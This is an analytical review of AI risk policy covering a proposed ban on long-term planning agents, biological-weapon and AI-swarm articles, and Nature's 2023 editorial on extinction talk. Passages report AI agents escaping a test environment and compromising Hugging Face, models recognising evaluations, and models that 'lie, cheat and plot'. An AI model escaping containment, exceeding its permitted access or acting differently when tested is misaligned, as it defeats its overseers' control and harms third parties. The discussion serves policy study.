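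### Reporting duties, production controls and enforcement

The prohibition would do little if governments learned about a banned agent only after its release. Cohen and colleagues therefore also propose mandatory reporting and production controls. For the threshold to work, a developer would have to report the computing power it had used or planned to use and the kind of training it was doing. A regulator would also need to know about large models that are not planners, because a developer might turn one into a planner.

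This last point is a problem for the exemption of imitators. Cohen accepted in the interview that predicting human text may require abilities well beyond those the text displays, and that somebody might unlock them by retraining the model for a different objective. Retraining usually takes far less computing power than building the model. A large imitator is therefore safe by his argument, but it is also the most valuable starting point for building a banned agent. Production controls have to cover who holds such models and how they use them, as well as chips and data centres.

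Two of the five authors, Kolt and Gillian Hadfield, had already been working on reporting, and both co-wrote *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). Because developers know much more than anyone else about their most advanced systems, the paper proposes that they share safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society. It also discusses legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting, which would give companies a reason to set up honest internal procedures, and independent auditors approved by the regulator, who could help catch any remaining misreporting.

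Within one country, the proposed ban seems enforceable for the largest training runs, which take a great many chips in a few places. It seems much harder to enforce for retraining, because a team inside a company that already has lawful access to a large model could turn it into a long-term planner without buying new equipment. An auditor would have to find the project in the company's own records, so whistleblowers would probably be more useful than inspectors.

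Developers would also have strong reasons to test the limits of the rule. It would restrict agents that pursue a customer's goal for months without supervision, which would be very valuable products. The rule would prevent harm to everyone, but the lost revenue would fall on a few companies, which would hire lawyers to argue that their products were below the threshold.

The hardest part of the proposal is getting other countries to comply. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) gives the usual objection that slowing American companies risks giving China an advantage. Cohen answers that the United States could sign treaties under which other countries adopt and verify similar rules, and restrict access to the necessary hardware where it expects diplomacy to fail. If he is right about the agents' incentives, a banned agent would endanger the country that built it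 as much as any other, so a government would have little reason to cheat unless it doubted his argument and saw a chance to get ahead. The treaty therefore depends on each side accepting the argument, or at least being able to check what the other is building.

Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) raises a different worry, which would remain even if every country complied. It opposes interventions that reduce competition among AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a chosen few, and argues that restrictions should address specific, measurable risks. Cohen and colleagues can reply that their ban applies to everyone, including the largest companies, and does not restrict other kinds of AI. The demand for a measurable risk is harder for them to meet, because they argue that nobody can measure this risk safely.

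Cohen did not expect a full ban soon. He told the Center for AI Policy that it might not be politically feasible, and that the idea might need more careful academic study before any legislature passed a law that could be sufficient. In the meantime, he favoured export controls on relevant hardware and more openness about large companies' safety tests. Both would be useful even if the argument about reward turned out to be wrong, and more openness would let outsiders see how often a model had recognised that it was being tested.

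## Articles on AI-enabled biological weapons and influence campaigns

Some opinion articles in Science and Nature warn of a specific hazard rather than advanced AI in general. Those on biological weapons and influence campaigns assume that an AI system does roughly what its user wants, and that the user wants to do harm. Their arguments therefore don't depend on the premise that a system might pursue its own goals and escape human control. However, the articles need to show that AI would help an attacker much more than textbooks, search engines and hired specialists already do, and that the remaining obstacles would not stop the attack.

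Three of these articles are about biology, and one is about influence campaigns. *AI and biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) is a Policy Forum from August 2024, and *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) is a Comment that Nature published three months later. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) appeared in Science on 5 February 2026. The article on influence campaigns, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), appeared two weeks earlier.

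| Article | Claimed route to harm | Who should act | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science, August 2024 | A model that can design useful viruses can also help design dangerous ones | National governments, including the United States | Mandatory tests before release for a narrow class of models |
| Nature, November 2024 | Somebody uses AI-assisted research to give a pathogen worrying new properties | Governments, with AI developers and biosecurity experts | Decide which risks matter most, and what testing and safeguards they need |
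| Science, January 2026 | Coordinated AI personas fake a public consensus | Platforms, regulators and AI developers | Monitor for coordination and make manipulation less profitable |
| Science, February 2026 | Developers train models on data about what makes a pathogen dangerous | Governments and research funders | Control access to a small share of new biological data |

### Testing biological models before release

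Biological AI models learn from data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. A model that designs a harmless virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells might also help somebody design a virus that evades vaccines. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that 2024 models could probably not contribute much to this, but they argue that later models might. Computing power and data are growing, scientists can already measure what makes a pathogen dangerous, and there is some evidence that models can produce designs unlike anything in nature.

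Four months later, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) described the research on the subject as nascent and often speculative, and concluded that current language models and biological tools did not pose an immediate risk. The Policy Forum had not claimed an immediate risk either, but called for tests to be in place before any model could fail them.

The proposed rules would initially cover models trained on very large quantities of biological data with more than 10²⁶ operations, and models trained with less computing power on especially sensitive data that few people can access. ESM3, a 2024 protein model and one of the largest of its kind, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a hundredth of the threshold. Almost all the models covered at first would therefore qualify because of their sensitive data.

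A US federal agency would test these models with help from the US AI Safety Institute. Asking a model to help make a real pandemic pathogen would be risky, so evaluators could use harmless stand-ins, for example by measuring the percentage of steps in making a benign virus that AI had fully automated. Officials would set a danger threshold in advance, presume that models should be open, and restrict access only to models that crossed the threshold. The rules would apply to companies as well as publicly funded laboratories.

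Developers had already promised to do some of this testing themselves. According to TIME, 175 people, including the co-author Anita Cicero, had signed voluntary commitments by the time the Policy Forum came out. Bloomfield and colleagues thought this was useful but not enough, and pointed out that nobody relies on voluntary promises to govern the handling of live Ebola virus. Academics are also under pressure to publish quickly, and few model developers are experts in biosecurity.

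A test before release can miss what a model learns afterwards. The developers of Evo, a model of genomes, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, then published the model for anyone to download. Within weeks, other scientists had undone this precaution by retraining Evo on data about viruses that infect humans, though these belonged to a harmless family. Three of the Policy Forum's authors had worked on Evo. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 2026 paper, recommends that evaluators consider what a model might learn from additional data, which is sensible but makes the test much more speculative.

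### Controlling new data

The February 2026 article proposes controls on a model's training data rather than on the model itself. It has twelve authors, five of whom also wrote the August 2024 Policy Forum. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) explain the scheme in more detail in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. The scheme sorts biological data into five levels by how much they would help a model learn dangerous abilities. The lowest level covers the vast majority of data and carries no restrictions. At the two highest levels, approved researchers would work inside a secure computing system that lets them analyse the data without removing a copy.

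The evidence that data matter this much comes from ESM3 and Evo 2, the successor to Evo, which both did noticeably worse on virus-related tasks after their developers excluded certain viral data. When some of the paper's authors retrained Evo 2 on the missing kind of data, it improved. These results support the proposal, but they also show that somebody with the data can undo the exclusion at little expense. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their levels assume a model can acquire an ability only if it has data closely related to it. Some models already predict from genetic sequences alone how well viruses will survive and spread. If this generalises, the levels would need revision.

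They propose that Congress set up an independent Pathogen Data Board to write objective rules for newly created data. Scientists would get a guaranteed timetable for decisions and a right of appeal. These provisions respond to problems with current privacy rules, under which American scientists have waited months for access to human genetic data and had little chance to challenge a refusal. The board's rules would not cover existing data, much of which is already public.

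Infectious-disease researchers have good reason to worry about delays. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia researcher asked how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of that pandemic and argued for exceptions during outbreaks. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. That helps once officials have recognised the outbreak, but it helps less beforehand, when vaccine designers are studying related viruses that have not yet caused one. Approved researchers would still have access to those data, though.

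The same researcher doubted in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) whether academic laboratories would adopt managed access. Secure systems with enough computing power to train AI models are expensive, and Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund one that small laboratories can use.

### Chatbots and novices in the laboratory

The Nature Comment deals with AI closer to what most people use. It opens with Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where researchers were assessing how well GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, could help people with standard laboratory tasks. Pannu and colleagues considered this one of only a handful of such efforts and argued that much more was needed. Their main request to governments, unlike that of the August Policy Forum, was to decide faster what counts as adequate testing.

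TIME's *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* reported in April 2025 that models were outscoring virologists on written questions about laboratory problems. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of experts on questions in their own specialities, according to a post for METR (2026) by a researcher who then helped test whether this translated into practical skill.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe the resulting trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without AI, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that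 modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a type of virus common in gene therapy. The staff who judged their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With only nine successes, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to AI raising it 2.6 times. The tasks were much harder than Hong and colleagues had expected when they planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, the rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase of that size.

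The AI group did better on measures of partial progress. On 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded than of the other group. For growing cells, the success rates were 68.8% and 55.3%. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

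The participants' behaviour suggests why the effect was small. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource, probably because videos show physical technique. Models often gave wrong answers on the task that required choosing the right DNA fragments, and novices would have had trouble noticing the errors. People who used AI more did not do better at growing cells.

The trial is good evidence that chatbots from mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists within two months. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds. It is much weaker evidence about skilled people, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question. It also does not test the August 2024 Policy Forum's claim about models that design new biological sequences, because no participant had to design a new pathogen.

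The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. It was harder in others, because participants had no teacher or colleagues and only four hours a day. Models have also improved since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which all three AI companies belong, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The funders had no authority over the design, and advance registration limited what anyone could have changed later.

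By contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts on computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The two results are consistent if AI mainly supplies knowledge and laboratory work mainly requires practice. In that case, AI could still help an attacker who already had laboratory experience.

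Anthropic's judgement in June 2026 depended on this difference. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic stated that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A trial of novices cannot test either claim. Anthropic also set the threshold, ran the assessment and made the decision itself, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues wanted an independent evaluation.

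Even a large effect in the laboratory would not raise the risk of an outbreak in proportion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked specialists and people with strong forecasting records how likely a human-caused outbreak would be if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They judged an outbreak twice as likely in that case. This seems reasonable, because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and enough luck to avoid getting caught.

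### Swarms of AI personas

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared aim while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses. The agents need little supervision and can work across several platforms. Platforms catch older networks of fake accounts largely because the accounts behave too much alike, a similarity that a swarm could avoid.

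The claimed harm depends on people judging an opinion partly by how many others hold it. A swarm could place the same idea in communities that normally disagree, so that each appears to have reached it independently. Swarms could also drive journalists and politicians out of public life through harassment, or fill the web with false material that later AI models learn from. In the most extreme case, they could wear down trust in courts and electoral commissions until postponing an election seemed acceptable. The article presents all of these as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond.

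Their evidence that the tools exist is fairly good. They cite studies in which readers rated falsehoods written by AI as more human-like than falsehoods written by people, and they cite deepfakes in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called Pravda duplicates articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers' software will collect them.

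The evidence that swarms would change many minds is weaker. The swarms article cites a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, the last two of whom also signed the article. In the experiment, people who believed in conspiracy theories became less convinced after talking with a chatbot. But they had agreed to a long one-to-one conversation in which the chatbot argued against the theory with evidence, which is a very different form of persuasion from a feed in which strangers seem to agree with each other.

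Schroeder and colleagues also discuss the best-known evidence against their argument. In Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues attribute part of this to the cost and slowness of human staff, which AI would reduce. AI could produce more posts and test more versions of them, but it is less clear that these posts would reach people outside the small group who already follow such accounts, or persuade them.

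They propose that platforms scan continuously for suspicious coordination, with public audits, and offer users a filter that labels or hides likely swarm posts. AI developers would submit models to standard tests of persuasiveness. A network of universities, charities and international bodies, called the "AI Influence Observatory", would collect evidence and publish incident reports. If a platform refused to comply, regulators could remove it from app stores or advertising markets.

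Looking for coordination instead of falsehood means no official has to decide what is true, but it risks flagging genuine protest movements, whose members often post similar things at the same time. Stronger identity checks would make fake accounts more expensive but could expose dissidents who need anonymity. The authors consider government-backed counter-messaging by AI the most dangerous of their suggestions, because a government could use it to suppress opponents.

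### Whether a narrow hazard is easier to test and to regulate

The biological articles benefit most from having a narrow hazard, because it gives researchers something definite to measure. Scientists can count how many novices finish a task, or train a model with and without a certain kind of data. But good tests are slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last laboratory session, and OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was still running. A regulator that required such a trial before every release would delay each model by most of a year. Computer-based tests are much quicker, but AI also does best on them, so they may exaggerate the danger.

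Influence campaigns are harder to test, though the hazard is just as specific. Schroeder and colleagues suggest releasing AI agents into simulated social networks. These simulations can show whether a detector catches a swarm of agents, but the simulated citizens respond only as their designers built them to. Measuring the full effect on real voters would require running an influence campaign on them.

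Whether governments adopt a proposal probably depends more on how many people have to change what they do than on how narrow the hazard is. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, 18 of the 20 biological models trained with the most computing power had an American co-author, so one government could have covered most of the leading developers in 2024. Nearly every government also condemns biological weapons, but governments are less united against political manipulation. Schroeder and colleagues note that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, and that platforms can earn more when fake accounts inflate their engagement figures.

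The data proposal is politically harder than a test for a few models. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasted it with the Trump administration's push for speed, including the Genesis Mission, a White House programme to train AI on very large scientific datasets. The proposal's main attraction is that it would leave most biological data open, but it is still unsettled how narrow the restrictions could be. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, asks whether controls could stop at data linked to human pathogens or would have to go further. If models can learn dangerous abilities from ordinary genetic sequences, the controls would have to cover data that laboratories worldwide now share freely, and would probably lose much of their scientific support.

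## Nature's 2023 editorial on present harms and doomsday talk

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Four weeks later Nature's editors replied with *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. They called narratives about existential risk "fearmongering" and asked for serious discussion of actual risks instead.

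Others had already taken the editors' position. In mid-May, two researchers argued in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI affects today. A week before the editorial, a group that included the machine-learning researchers Bernhard Schölkopf and Sepp Hochreiter made a similar case in The Conversation's *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks*, so ethicists were not the only ones who held this view.

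The editorial makes four claims:

1. Talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI does now.
2. Such talk serves the companies that build AI.
3. It lets a narrow group decide which risks matter.
4. Governments should act on the harms that are already visible.

All four claims could be true even if extinction were a real danger. To conclude that people should "stop talking" about it, the editors also had to assume that the danger is too speculative to be worth the time. Much of the criticism of the editorial is about that assumption.

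### Whether extinction talk distracts

The editors compared extinction talk to "a magician's sleight of hand". Crawford and Calo had made a similar complaint in Nature in 2016. Within a month of the editorial, the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly published a reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), in which they called it absurd to assume that people can't worry about two things at the same time. Both had a stake in the dispute, since Connelly was director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Price had been its academic director.

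Their answer is a little too simple, because a minister with time for only one bill does have to choose. Bengio and colleagues give a better reply, that the choice is not either/or because the two kinds of risk often share remedies. Outside audits, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers would help expose both a biased hiring tool and a model that can plan a cyberattack. But protecting a model from foreign hackers does nothing for someone wrongly refused a welfare payment by a faulty program, so some money and staff can go to only one kind of risk.

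Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments to test whether talk of existential risk from AI distracts the public from its immediate harms. They published the results in PNAS, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice.

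Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. A second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how significant they would be.

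The table shows the change in average ratings among people who read the extinction headlines. The p-value in brackets is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests.

| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 (<0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI can cause immediate harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 (<0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
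| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Immediate harms would be significant (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's potential for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their ratings of immediate harms mostly rose slightly too, whereas distraction would have lowered them.

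The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports Nature's editors. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level, and the larger June study did not replicate it. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall of 0.42 looks unlikely but a small one is still possible. I would also be wary of the scale, because respondents gave extinction about the same impact rating as bias or job losses, so many of them can't have been using it literally.

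Hoes and Gilardi do not seem to have wanted this result. The online commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* objected that Hoes had announced the result by contrasting current threats with "sci-fi doom", and took this as a sign that any bias was against the extinction warnings. Gilardi said in the University of Zurich's press release that the public discourse "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which is almost what Bengio and colleagues had written.

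### What the experiments leave untested

Participants could raise one score without lowering another, whereas a newspaper that prints a story about extinction has less room for one about facial recognition. If extinction talk displaces anything, it probably does so in the decisions of editors, legislators and funders, which the experiments did not examine. The experiments supplied the headlines and measured reactions to five of them immediately after reading, which may differ from the effect of several years of coverage.

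A better test would count committee hearings, regulators' staff and research grants by subject before and after May 2023. There is little evidence of this kind. According to Nature's January 2026 article, US states passed 82 AI-related bills in 2024, so lawmaking did not stall during the debate about extinction. But that total does not show how many of the bills dealt with present harms, or how many would have passed without the debate.

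Governments did spend money on advanced AI, including £100 million that Britain put into its Foundation Model Taskforce in 2023. It is unclear whether any of that money would otherwise have gone to work on discrimination or misinformation, because a new priority often attracts new funding.

Campaigners have found that extinction struggles to hold the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue from message testing and earlier research that warnings about it have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. This makes it even less plausible that extinction warnings distract the public from present harms, though it also suggests they may do little to move voters. The distraction claim is probably false for the public, but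 it remains an open question for governments and funders.

### Whether it serves the companies

Nature's editors wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry", in their view by encouraging countries to compete for the technology. A writer for The Wire Science suggested that companies have a simpler motive, since warning of a hypothetical threat costs them much less than dealing with the harm their products already do.

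Even if this is right, a warning can be convenient for the people who give it and still be true. This explanation also covers only some of the warnings, since Bengio worked at a university and Hinton had left Google that May, saying he wanted to speak freely about AI's dangers. Price and Connelly advise decision-makers to ignore attacks on a messenger's motives unless they bear on the credibility of the advice. The motives of a chief executive who is raising money do bear on it, so the editors' suspicion was reasonable for some of the signatories.

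Events in 2026 offer some support to both sides. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pausing development is expensive, which makes it hard to see as marketing.

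But companies can believe their warnings and still lobby for looser rules. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* points out that the firms asking for government action also want a huge expansion of data centres. Weeks earlier, Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang had joined a meeting of G20 technology ministers where the US government promoted a hands-off approach to regulation. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treating the extinction story as something the industry has imposed.

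Later events have gone against the editors' prediction that such talk weakens the case for regulation. In the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), the columnist complains that politicians raced to propose limits on AI research after an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The prediction about investment is harder to judge. The columnist notes that a leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market flotation warned of "existential risks to humanity". The warning is poor evidence of either sincerity or salesmanship, because companies list dangers in a prospectus partly so that investors can't sue them later.

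### Who gets a hearing

The editors also wanted Britain's forthcoming AI summit to invite researchers who study AI's harms and representatives of communities that AI has harmed or might harm. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), an economist's post on the blog Marginal Revolution, dismissed this as "standard lameness" and sided with the people worried about extinction, because the editors had rejected their concerns "without engagement".

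The editorial's demand for wider invitations is sensible, but it does not support the headline. A summit can invite welfare claimants and trade unionists and still discuss extinction, and some of them might want it to. The guest list is narrow because of whom the organisers count as experts.

Science also published an editorial on the same subject, *AI safety on whose terms?* (Lazar and Nelson, 2023), on 14 July 2023. It argued that the technical agenda then dominating AI safety could not answer the critical questions. Seth Lazar is a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, had been acting director of the White House science office.

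Lazar and Nelson wanted a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Suppose a government uses a model to detect benefit fraud. A technical test measures how often the model is wrong. A sociotechnical study would also examine whether claimants can appeal, whether the office has enough staff to hear them, and who saves money when the model wrongly refuses a payment. Such questions also matter for more advanced systems, because a safeguard that works in the laboratory is useless if the company switches it off under competitive pressure.

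Lazar and Nelson's complaint differed from Nature's. They objected to how people were studying future dangers, not to the subject itself, and wrote that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the "current and potential dangers of advanced AI". *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* later took up their proposal and found significant overlap between the two camps in what they wanted from AI.

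Lazar and Nelson also gave the best concrete hint that concern about extreme risk was distracting from present harms. Major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems. If the companies moved money from those teams to safety research, Nature's editors would have a good example. But the cuts may have had other causes, as technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff that year.

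### Acting on harms that are already visible

Hardly anyone disputes that governments should act on AI's present harms, but people disagree over whether they should do so before addressing extreme risks or instead of it. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, an August 2023 TIME article by Alan Chan and Jan Brauner, who later signed the 2024 Science article, argued for doing both. It said that work on AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction. A regulator that has learned to investigate a discriminatory algorithm would at least have staff, legal powers and some experience of reading company records.

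Governments were already talking about present harms. On the day Britain's summit opened, Vice President Kamala Harris called for action on "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. Brian Chen, policy director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, objected in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) that the speech still tied policy to the idea of safe AI. His reaction suggests that merely mentioning present harms would not have satisfied the editorial's allies.

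*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) says governments should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits, without drawing an arbitrary line between safety and topics such as bias. That requires comparing very different harms. A Lancet commission on global health threats made a similar comparison on a larger scale in 2026. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja może unicestwić ludzkość* (2026), it estimated that obesity could cost 23.1 billion years of healthy life by the end of the century, income inequality 13.8 billion, and malicious, uncontrolled AI 10.4 billion. It also judged that only AI and nuclear war could wipe out humanity. The commission stressed how uncertain its AI figures were. Both sides of the debate over present harms and extinction risk could cite its findings, since AI ranks below obesity in lost years but above it in the worst case.

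Since 2023, AI agents have broken into another company's systems without instructions, so part of what the editors set aside as doomsday is now a present harm covered by their fourth claim. The Los Angeles Times columnist replies that the agents were still under their handlers' control, and that the handlers had encouraged the behaviour and stopped paying attention. Even so, a regulator would have to act on the handlers' conduct.

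### Whether the danger is too speculative to discuss

Price (2024) developed his criticism into a longer article, *Big bang, low bar*. It starts from the risk management rule that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He compares the editors with the NASA managers who launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite engineers' warnings that the cold could damage its seals, and all seven people on board died.

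Price uses commercial aviation to give a rough idea of how low the acceptable risk should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, there is about one accident for every 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the whole species. Anyone setting the danger aside would therefore need to be extraordinarily confident, and Price thinks that Nature could not possibly have had the expertise to justify that confidence.

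The most serious challenge to this comes from people who deny that there is a probability to compare with the bar, such as Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the American think tank RAND. The Los Angeles Times column quotes his recent remark that extinction forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", since each depends on untestable assumptions. He and his colleagues had studied nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate manipulation as routes to extinction, and found that all three would require human action and that anyone attempting one would face major constraints.

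Price had anticipated part of this. The Challenger engineers had no large trials either, and decision-makers often have to work with rough, contested estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. Vermeer's team concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out", which meets Price's standard.

Price's rule is a good argument against telling people to stop talking. It is much less useful for deciding how a regulator should divide its budget, because that also depends on whether any available measure would reduce the danger. Price accepts that time and money are limited.

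Many experts appear to think both that catastrophic AI risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in AI. He found that 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, so the exact shares are unreliable. The two views are compatible, since a researcher can think that extinction gets too many headlines and still want somebody to work on it.

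### Nature's line before and after 2023

The 2023 editorial was a change of tone for Nature. In 2016 an American think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, gave its mocking "Luddite award" to a group of people worried about AI, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. According to BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?*, Nature defended their "legitimate concerns" and accused the think tank of "fanciful futurism".

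The 2023 editorial drew letters from readers, and Nature does not seem to have withdrawn it, but the journal later softened its position again. In a December 2024 editorial whose title begins "More-powerful AI is coming", it asked academic and industry scientists to oversee the technology together. In January 2026 it called for the world to come together on "AI safety", the term used by many of the people it had criticised. As in 2023, it wanted governments to legislate and noted who was missing, this time the poorer countries where there had been little lawmaking on AI. It also criticised the US federal government for cancelling AI policy work and challenging state laws.

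Other parts of the journal have given more space to dangers the editors once called fearmongering. Nature Asia's *Volume 646 Number 8084*, a contents page from October 2025, lists a news feature about AI models that "lie, cheat and plot murder", though a news feature is journalism and does not give the journal's view. The editors' own interests have also widened. In a March 2026 editorial in Nature Asia's *Volume 651 Number 8107*, they asked institutions, funders and publishers to respond to AI systems that do research.

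Two articles from August 2026 show that Nature still publishes the older argument, although outside contributors may have written them. *How to manage AI risks while reaping the benefits* (2026) credits Europe's lawmakers with much of the work of regulation. *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence* (2026), published four days earlier, reuses wording from the 2023 headline for a different reason. The 2023 editorial objected to discussion of a speculative disaster, while the 2026 article objects that companies are racing to replace workers instead of building tools that make them better at their jobs.

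## Evidence-based and precautionary policy in Science

In 2023 Nature's editors thought human extinction from AI was too speculative to discuss. The dispute in Science has been more about how much governments need to know before they make rules, and researchers have taken two positions.

Under evidence-based AI policy, rules should rest on scientific evidence about risks and help produce more of it. Under the precautionary approach, a possible severe and irreversible harm justifies acting before anyone has established how likely it is. Supporters of both allow for regulation and accept that evidence about the most extreme risks is thin.

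Supporters of evidence-based policy and supporters of precaution disagree about what governments should do while evidence is missing. Supporters of evidence-based policy would use the time for testing, disclosure and research, and delay rules that restrict what companies may build or release. Supporters of precaution would restrict some things now and relax the rules if the danger turned out to be small. The two sides also disagree about the burden of proof. Evidence-based policy requires whoever wants a restriction to show that there is a risk for it to reduce, while a precautionary rule puts the burden on the developer, as Bengio and colleagues proposed with their safety cases.

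### Marginal risk and open models

Supporters of evidence-based policy usually measure danger by marginal risk, the risk that AI adds to what people already face from existing technology such as search engines. A chatbot that repeats a Wikipedia page on smallpox adds almost nothing, however alarming the page is. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a test with six steps. They designed it for the misuse of open foundation models, general-purpose models whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. One of their examples was fake sexual images of real people:

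1. Identify the threat. The culprits are mostly individuals or online groups who target people they know or public figures.
2. Describe the existing risk. People had long used Photoshop for this, and a Telegram bot running on older software had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women.
3. Describe the existing defences. A non-profit, for example, coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.
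4. Look for evidence that open models add risk. Users can adapt them to depict a particular person, non-experts can then use the adapted model, and there have been several real cases.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself. The models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can take them back, but platforms can remove the adapted versions and the images.
6. State the uncertainties, such as whether the misuse would move to encrypted services.

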